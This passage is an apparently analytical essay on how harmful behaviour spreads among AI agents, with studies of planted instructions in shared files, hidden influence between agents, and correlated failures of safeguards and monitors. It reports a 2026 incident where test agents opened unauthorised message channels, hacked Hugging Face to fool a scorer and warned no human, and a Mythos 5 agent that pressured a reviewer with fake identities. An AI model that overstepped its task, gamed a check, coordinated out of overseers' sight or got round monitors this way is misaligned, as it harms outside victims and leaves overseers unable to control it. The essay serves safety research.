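The same z is the share of a large population that the outbreak eventually reaches. It is 31% when R is 1.2, 58% when R is 1.5 and 94% when R is 3. An outbreak with an R of 1.5 would therefore be large enough for a catastrophe that requires half of all agents, but not for one that requires two-thirds.

### Uneven networks

Agents with many contacts are more likely to pick up a harmful behaviour and can pass it to more others. If each agent has d links, and T is the chance that the behaviour crosses a link, then in a random network

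R = T × (average of d² − average of d) / (average of d).

Suppose agents have four links on average. If each has exactly four, spread can take off once T exceeds 33%. If nine agents in ten have two links and the rest have 22, the average is still four, but the threshold falls to 8.3%.

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applied this idea to 33,105 code changes that AI agents submitted to 2,731 public software projects. The paper treated two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. In thirteen projects, a fault could have kept spreading even if it crossed fewer than one in twenty links. Those projects contained 42.5% of all the changes, and one company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in them.

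Russo measured opportunities for spread, not actual spread. Changes also tend to cluster around popular files, so many links may lead back to changes that already contain the fault. The true thresholds could therefore be higher than they would be in a random network.

In the same work, the test for telling contagion from a common cause is whether correcting the original error fixes the whole program. In a hypothetical example, one agent writes billing code that wrongly leaves out the last day of each month. A second agent's test then fails, and the agent makes it pass by adding the same error to its own code. If the first agent's code were only a common cause, correcting it would fix the program, but the second agent's code now contains the error too.

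### When one neighbour is not enough

Sometimes an agent adopts a behaviour only after enough others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprovoked, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who would join after one rioter needs two instead, the riot stops at a single person, even though the crowd is almost the same.

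Duncan Watts later studied this rule on networks, where each member responds to the share of its neighbours that have changed. More links can then make spread harder. An agent that changes when a fifth of its contacts have changed needs one of them to change if it has five, but two if it has ten. Watts found that a small start can set off a large cascade only if enough members will change after a single neighbour does.

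Language-model agents seem to follow a mixture of these rules. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told copies of a small Mistral model to act as social-media users who wanted engagement, and asked each copy whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. So the number of contacts who had shared the post mattered as well as the proportion.

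A post's content mattered most when agents had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. In a sparse network of 1,000 agents, the gun post could spread from 1.6% of agents to 73%. The other posts spread more gradually as the researchers increased the number of agents sharing them at the start.

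Artificial agents may also need less encouragement than people to adopt a behaviour. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the choices from two earlier experiments with people, one on supporting energy policies and one on switching messaging apps. Each experiment had about 280 participants, and each model answered as if it were one of them. In both experiments, all five models adopted an option when a smaller share of others had adopted it than people needed.

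Feng and colleagues then simulated networks in which GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the people. When 1% of members adopted at the start, support for an energy policy ended up 1.14 times as high as in a network made up only of people, and 2.22 times as many members switched apps. The models are old and the choices were harmless, so this is weak evidence that today's agents would copy harmful behaviour more readily than people.

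Agents' positions in a network can matter more than their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. Once the population had settled on a word, a committed minority always chose a different one. On the most uneven network, the median share needed to change everyone's choice was 3% (k = 300) if the minority had the most links, 16% (k = 1,600) if it was placed at random and 35% (k = 3,500) if it had the fewest. These agents gained by agreeing with one another, but an agent may gain nothing by copying harmful behaviour.

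A bad example sometimes has less influence in a denser network. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and observed how the others responded. Agents in chains and rings changed their decisions most, and those in densely connected groups changed least. An agent in a chain hears from only one other agent, without the many unbiased answers it would also hear in a dense group. In a star-shaped network, replacing the central agent's answer had a larger effect than replacing one at the edge.

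However, a dense network is not a complete defence. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias accumulated in every network shape it tested. In simulations with Llama 3.2, *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents' opinions shifted disproportionately as their exposure to persistently biased agents increased.

### Malicious instructions in shared files

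The most direct measurements of R come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated people who used AI assistants. The assistants had private memories and could not message one another, but they read and wrote files that their users exchanged. In the largest tests, each with 30 assistants, the researchers planted malicious instructions in three files. They ran this test three times with each of four models.

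| Model | Early R | Later R | Assistants affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R fell as fewer unaffected assistants remained, and the later figures are also somewhat too low because assistants affected late had less time to affect others. The early figures are imprecise because they are based on only 19 to 30 assistants per model, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised Kimi's figure. They are still good evidence that R can exceed 1 in such a setting.

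Across all the runs, the 20% of affected assistants that spread the behaviour most caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% affected nobody else. Epidemiologists call this superspreading. It makes outbreaks less likely to take off, but they grow faster when they do. With Kimi's R of 2.12, the spread from a single failure would die out by chance about 17% of the time in the simplest model, which ignores this unevenness. With the unevenness measured for Kimi, it would die out about 68% of the time. Seeing a few failures die out is therefore poor evidence that the next one will.

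Files could also keep an outbreak going after an assistant had finished with them. One file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, so clearing the memory of the assistant that wrote it would not have been enough. Checking the most widely read files could prevent much of the spread. A general-purpose classifier also caught all the affected memories from the main attack. However, when the researchers asked it whether an instruction came from someone other than the user, it wrongly flagged 4 of 24 legitimate instructions.

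### Warnings, and messages with nothing to warn about

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that make an agent pass them on. It tested teams of six coding agents, and chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea can spread widely once each agent meets more than 1/p others. In one set of tests p was about a half, so meeting more than two others would be enough.

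Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but no misaligned ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The ideas also changed as agents retold them. In one chain, a message about AI superiority turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts. An idea can therefore have an R above 1 while its harmful part has an R below 1.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to develop versions that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to remove the instructions. If a warning gave full immunity and R was otherwise 2.1, warning just over half of the agents at random would bring R below 1. Giving agents a task also helped, because they often forgot to pass the idea on. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas pose a "real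 but currently limited risk". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, interprets their results as showing that the risk is currently easy to mitigate.

There are two reasons for caution. Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, so ideas that arise naturally in large groups of agents might spread more easily than those the researchers created. Spread can also occur without any message that a warning would cover or a filter would catch. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a preference for a number that its model associated with a particular animal, then let it talk to the next agent in a chain of six. Agents further along became more likely to name that animal as their favourite, although none of the conversations analysed mentioned it. In a separate test, a similar hidden influence made other agents answer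 questions less truthfully.

Anderson thinks this kind of hidden influence would be much harder to filter or monitor. But it weakened at each step along the chain, so the experiment shows that it can pass from one agent to another without showing that it can sustain its own spread.

### Errors and the links that correct them

R could be quite different for ordinary errors than for the malicious instructions in these experiments, because the instructions were designed to spread and agents can check errors against evidence. The links that spread errors also let agents compare answers.

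Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can be both accurate and safe from spreading errors. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each takes the majority of its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. But each link also carries errors, and if every agent has d links,

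R = q × τ × d,

where τ is the average exposure that an agent in error creates through each link, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error.

With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, R is 0.64 with 16 links and reaches 1 with 25, so anything from 16 to 24 links meets both requirements. If q is two thirds, R is 1.28 with 16 links, and no network meets both. The accuracy calculation assumes independent answers. If errors are correlated, like those Kohli measured, extra links would improve accuracy less but could still spread mistakes.

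The trade-off changes if each agent can send only a fixed amount of information. Adding recipients then weakens every link, and R stays the same however many links there are.

Niu and colleagues also planted false claims among six Grok 4.3 agents in 36 tasks. On average, the first agent passed the claim to a third of its neighbours: 0.67 agents when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claims spread further. The claims reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. Six agents are too few to show whether an outbreak would sustain itself, but the spread from the first agent matches the formula well.

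### Agents that continue what others began

Evidence on misaligned behaviour is thinner. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 2026) proposes that loss of control spreads through groups of agents the way an epidemic does. An agent occasionally invents a harmful shortcut (mutation), others adopt it (contagion), and some later correct themselves (recovery). If contagion outpaces recovery, even a very rare mutation can affect a large group.

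Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step in 20 simulated scenarios. On normal tasks, four models carried out harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time. When the models received a record of harmful work already in progress and an instruction to continue, they did so 40% to 95% of the time. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result. An agent that would refuse a harmful request may therefore still continue harmful work that seems to be already under way.

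Wu and colleagues presented the record as the agent's own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a message from another agent. They also generated the harmful examples with a modified model. Their 20 scenarios are too few to measure how often mutations occur naturally, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an outbreak that started and spread by itself.

Many agents misbehaving at once isn't enough to show contagion either, because, as Anderson points out, something in a shared environment could affect them all. Even in the Hugging Face attack, it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another. A misaligned agent might also hide its aims instead of spreading them, so the R of a malicious instruction is a poor guide to the R of a misaligned goal.

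### How diversity changes the threshold

Diversity can stop an outbreak if a behaviour spreads less easily between different kinds of agent. Suppose one affected agent affects three others in a population of identical agents, so R is 3. Now divide the population into four equal lineages, each a family of models with a shared origin. If agents meet at random and transmission between lineages happens at a tenth of the usual rate, then

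R = 3 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.975,

just below take-off. A first failure would still lead to about 40 failures on average.

But more lineages also bring more distinct flaws that could cause a first failure. Suppose each lineage has a 1% chance per year of causing a first failure, however many copies are running. In a very large population, the simplest model then gives these annual risks.

| Lineages | R | One failure suffices | It takes ten failures | It takes half of all agents |
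|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.975 | 3.9% | 1.0% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 9.6% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

If one failure is enough for catastrophe, every added lineage raises the risk. If half of all agents must fail, two lineages are riskier than one, but four almost eliminate the risk. If ten failures are enough, four lineages are no safer than one, because a first failure still grows to ten about 24% of the time. Bringing R below 1 therefore protects well against catastrophes that require a large share of a big population to fail, but less well against those that require only a small fixed number of failures.

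The benefit also depends on the lineages mixing. If companies mainly connect their own agents to one another, so that 70% of contacts are within a lineage, R is 2.19 even with four lineages. A dominant lineage also reduces the benefit, because in this example any lineage that makes up more than a third of the population can sustain an outbreak by itself.

The one-tenth rate is an assumption. Weckbecker and colleagues' hidden associations depend on the model's architecture, which suggests that some influences would barely spread between lineages. But many of the instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed using Claude Haiku 4.5 also worked on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company, while none worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as Haiku. Counting companies may therefore be a poor way to estimate how far a harmful instruction could spread. If transmission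 between lineages were half the usual rate instead of a tenth, R would be 1.875 with four lineages, and the outbreak could grow.

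## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

Most of the evidence that AI agents influence one another comes from small experiments and simulations. In July 2026 it happened by accident on a much larger scale, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

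Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One is a technical report from OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

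According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

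### What happened

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store, which they misused to communicate and to reach the internet.

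About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file, and more agents start leaving notes |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the store. A security alert leads staff to their message board, but the staff let the test continue |
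| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing |
| July 8 | An agent starts a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more join in |
| July 12 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine |
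| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–21 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach, and it tells the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

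The attack was also pointless, because the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how to fool this scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

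### One agent to start the channel

If failure is defined as starting an unauthorised channel, one agent was enough to cause it. The agent that started the main board had decided that its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board.

Stopping that agent would probably not have prevented the attack. Five hours earlier, another agent had started a different board, which never became as popular. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra counts two more boards in the same software store and at least two places on the open internet where agents exchanged messages.

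With so many agents running, even a very rare failure becomes likely. OpenAI has not published the exact number, but if there were 20,000 and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a channel, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86%. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test. If they had the same effect on starting a channel, the 86% chance would fall to 2%.

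However, the agents' chances were probably not independent. The research model was in training while the earlier message board was running, so its copies may all have learned the habit.

### How many agents the attack took

Several agents contributed to the break-in. The one that started the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Another found them, and later found the first way into the company's systems. A third reproduced this method and shared it, and a fourth ran commands on the servers. But the attack may have been possible with fewer agents.

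Some evidence suggests that one agent could have been enough for the break-in. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to a single copy of the research model. Hugging Face's own account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, describes the intruder as one autonomous agent, although Hugging Face may have been unable to see how many agents were involved. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites a study by Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents using the same amount of computing. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, because agents working in parallel give defenders less time to respond.

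Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Their clearest example concerns the scorer, not Hugging Face. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so at least one other agent is needed to see how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had stopped.

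The value of k for the break-in itself is unknown. Finding it would require giving one agent the same time and tools without the message board, and neither report describes such a test.

To see when sharing matters most, suppose an attack requires three discoveries and each agent has the same independent chance of making each one.

| Chance of making each discovery | One agent succeeds alone | At least one of 700 succeeds without sharing | 700 succeed by sharing |
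|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the discoveries are hard, an attack will almost certainly fail without a shared channel and almost certainly succeed with one. Separating the agents achieves little if the discoveries are easy. Either way, three agents with the right discoveries would be enough, so 700 attackers would be far more than a minimal winning coalition.

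### Twelve hundred agents and no warning

If a single warning would have led OpenAI to stop the agents, the attack could continue only while every agent that knew about it stayed silent. This is a best-shot structure if silence counts as the failure.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that tried to warn a human, and found none. Between three and six agents considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious, but did not report it.

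If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning a human, the probability that none did would have been 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. That probability would reach 5% only if each agent's chance of warning a human were no more than 0.25%.

So either the agents were much less likely than 1% to give a warning, or they were not independent. Both are probably true. Fewer than one agent in 200 considered giving a warning. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they read each other's messages. Even a modest common cause would make it unsurprising that none of them gave a warning. In the mixture used earlier, if all the agents share one draw 10% of the time, the probability that none gives a warning is 9.9%, although each agent still has a 1% chance of giving one.

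The agents may also have had no obvious way to reach a human, but this can't be the whole explanation, because none of them looked for one. One agent had found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should write to a dataset's owner, though only to request access, not to give a warning. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person.

It is also uncertain whether a warning would have worked. OpenAI's staff had learned about an earlier message board in June and let the test continue, and an internal team had noticed similar activity in May. If each warning had only a 50% chance of being acted on, independent of the others, the six-in-a-million chance would rise to 0.24%.

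### Why the agents acted alike

One explanation is that the agents shared dispositions. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model, partly because it sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Agents on the message board also came up with some of the same ideas separately. Two invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently without one copying the other.

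The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which might explain why none of them reported it. OpenAI's figures support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If 20,000 agents were running, only 6% of them were on the board, and their failure to report it is weak evidence of what the other 94% would have done.

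Peer influence could explain why so many joined the attack at once. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. One attacker admitted that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

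However, agents got information from the board as well as encouragement. If they all wanted to fool the scorer, they might have attacked as soon as they learned how, whatever their peers were doing. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The sudden rise doesn't establish contagion, and neither report estimates a reproduction number.

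The third possibility is that training had taught the agents to defer to one another. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training generalised, so agents began collaborating through improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases increased sharply.

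Agents on the board often followed orders. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Another agent hesitated to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then agreed after its peers pressed it to keep a promise. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour seemed to join because of an assignment or a division of labour. The agent that invented one of the riskiest experiments also backed out of its own turn.

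Shared dispositions seem to best explain which agents reached the board, and news of a way in seems to best explain when they attacked. Deference explains the sacrifices better than it explains the attack. Separating these causes properly would take experiments, such as giving the same agents a board that contained facts but no instructions. But the investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI says its own researchers no longer have access to it.

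The causes need different remedies. Separating the agents would remove peer influence, but an agent that never thinks of warning anyone would be no more likely to do so. Training agents not to take orders from strangers would reduce deference, but might also make them worse at legitimate teamwork.

The agents also had a modest aim, which was to pass a test. Anderson argues that future groups will tend to have more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, but he acknowledges that this group stuck to its test. Cotra is more alarmed, and feels that the attack is more than halfway from the simpler cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The attack's scale and planning justify some of that alarm. But a takeover would also require agents to keep a plan hidden from people who were looking for it, and the investigators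 found only rare and weak signs that these agents were trying to hide from people.

### Mythos 5, and agents from different developers

A smaller incident later that month mainly involved another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models, during which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

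One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, but these are not nine independent failures if some agents built on others' work.

The conditions resembled OpenAI's in some ways. AISI had switched off the filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Schneier (2026) read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that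 their actions were real. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, acknowledged that they were going beyond their task, so that attack is stronger evidence of misalignment.

The Mythos 5 case suggests that unsanctioned coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its agents to work together in a similar way, which would give both incidents a common cause, but this is unconfirmed. Other kinds of misbehaviour are widespread. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

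None of this shows that agents from different developers would cooperate. Every agent known to have attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI. So did a different model that later built on what the attackers had left behind, which Cotra described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ajeya Cotra*. AISI tested models from two developers side by side and did not report that they cooperated.

It is equally unclear whether an agent from another developer would have given a warning. If the OpenAI agents stayed silent because of something they all shared, adding another hundred copies would hardly have made a warning more likely. Adding one agent from another developer, with an independent 10% chance of giving a warning, would have cut the probability that no agent gave one by a tenth. But that agent could also have started its own channel or given the attackers a discovery they lacked.

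## Safeguards in layers: when every one must fail

None of OpenAI's agents warned a human about the attack on Hugging Face, but developers don't have to rely on agents reporting one another. They can surround a model with several safeguards and hope that at least one stops a dangerous act. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting this approach, combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. In an example from Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a model learns to refuse harmful requests, and filters check what users send and what the model produces.

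Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. They are a best-shot structure, because harm follows only if every layer fails. Here, a layer fails when it doesn't stop a dangerous case, and n is the number of layers. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for an accident to happen.

If four layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases and fail independently, only 1 dangerous case in 10,000 gets past all four. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. Under the mixture used earlier, the ten are safer than the one only if the correlation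 between their failures is below about 0.1.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask whether AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. Three of the seven techniques they compare fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. With AI feedback, another model rates the answers using written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor at the task.

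The other four would change more. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and the results help train a stronger AI. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

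The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai think each condition could defeat.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the technique's extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
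| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning from existing research, without running experiments. They count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a non-negligible chance that the technique will fail.

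The three techniques that are easiest to adopt all fail under five of the seven conditions, largely because they depend on the same training process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions but cost more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, since only the last condition in the table makes both fail. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that relying on the three easy techniques alone carries a high risk. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, and suggest that public money might pay for approaches such as Scientist AI that companies would find too expensive.

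Foom, a science journalism website, reported the result more strongly, writing that the usual methods all tend to fail at once in certain foreseeable situations. Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have published documents that mention it.

### How well the judgements hold up

The conclusion about the three easy techniques is fairly robust, because three of the five shared conditions would remain even if critics overturned two. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden flaw that made it misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks failed to remove the flaw, even in combination. One flaw can therefore survive several layers, but the experiment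 didn't measure how often such a flaw would arise by accident.

The favourable judgements are less reliable. According to the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Correcting this would give the technique four failure modes instead of two. Representation engineering has two and is much cheaper.

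Representation engineering does well partly because the seven conditions in the table leave out one way it might fail. Dung and Mai mention in their introduction that it might not work if dangerous behaviour isn't linked to stable patterns inside the model.

Considering the conditions one at a time also makes some combinations look safer than they are. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering had missed, but only if the debaters don't collude. Deceptive models seem especially likely to collude, so both techniques could easily fail together.

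Techniques that share a failure mode won't necessarily fail together. Suppose three techniques fail only under a condition that arises 10% of the time, and each then fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. Each technique fails 2% of the time overall, and all three fail together 0.08% of the time. This is a hundred times the rate for fully independent failures, but a twenty-fifth of the 2% rate if they always failed together. Dung and Mai's table would look the same in all three cases, so it can show where to look for correlated failures but not how large the correlation is.

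Their comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests. These might fail in different ways from training, because they give people another chance to catch a model whose training went wrong.

### The floor that shared failures set

Suppose a share s of dangerous cases defeats every layer, and each layer independently misses a fraction m of the rest. The share that gets past all n layers is

s + (1 − s) × m^n,

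which can never fall below s. The beta factor and the error floor of majority votes set similar limits. The table compares fully independent layers with layers that have 1% of dangerous cases in common, with m at 10%.

| Layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 1% of cases defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

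In both columns, the fourth layer stops about 9 more dangerous cases in every 10,000. That removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk when the layers are independent, but only about 8% with the shared failures.

A weaker layer can reduce risk much more than a stronger one if it fails in different cases. Suppose a developer has three of these layers and can add one more. A stronger layer of the same kind, which misses only 1% of ordinary cases but shares the blind spot, would leave the risk at about 1.00%. A layer that misses half of all dangerous cases, and the same share of those that defeat the other layers, would lower it to 0.55%. Even a layer that misses 90% of all cases would reduce the risk slightly more than the stronger layer, as long as its failures were independent of the others'.

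Shared weaknesses can be hard to see in advance because they may be unrelated to how each layer works. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. Each system could work without the other two, but all three had lines running through the tail.

The failures of AI safeguards overlap partly because some harmful requests are harder to stop than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this overlap for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The highest correlation, 0.646, was between the failures of two probes trained on the same data to look for signs of harm at different depths of the same network. This was only 0.026 above the baseline for defences without a shared mechanism, so most of the correlation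 probably came from differences in how hard the requests were to stop, as with the programs that Eckhardt and Lee studied.

That comparison tested attacks on each safeguard separately. But a stack of safeguards fails only if a single prompt gets past all of them, so an attacker with a different successful prompt for each layer hasn't yet beaten the stack. To find s, a developer needs to run the same prompts against every layer, as in the paper's second test.

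### Monitors that share a blind spot

Adding more monitors of the same kind has a similar limit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a group of monitors that watch an AI agent, such as one that trades for a bank.

Each monitor takes a noisy reading of how risky the agent's behaviour is. If each reading's error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average of N readings has an error variance of

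σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

Adding monitors shrinks the second term but leaves rσ² unchanged. With r at 0.3, five monitors remove 56% of a single monitor's variance, and an unlimited number would remove 70%. The same formula, inverted, gives the figure of 2.18 independent votes for Kohli's nine-model panel.

The remaining error delays detection without preventing it, but the delay may still allow a disaster. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, an agent's borrowing drifts upwards and passes its limit after 20 seconds. Checks every tenth of a second detect the problem in about 3.5 seconds on average, leaving plenty of time to act.

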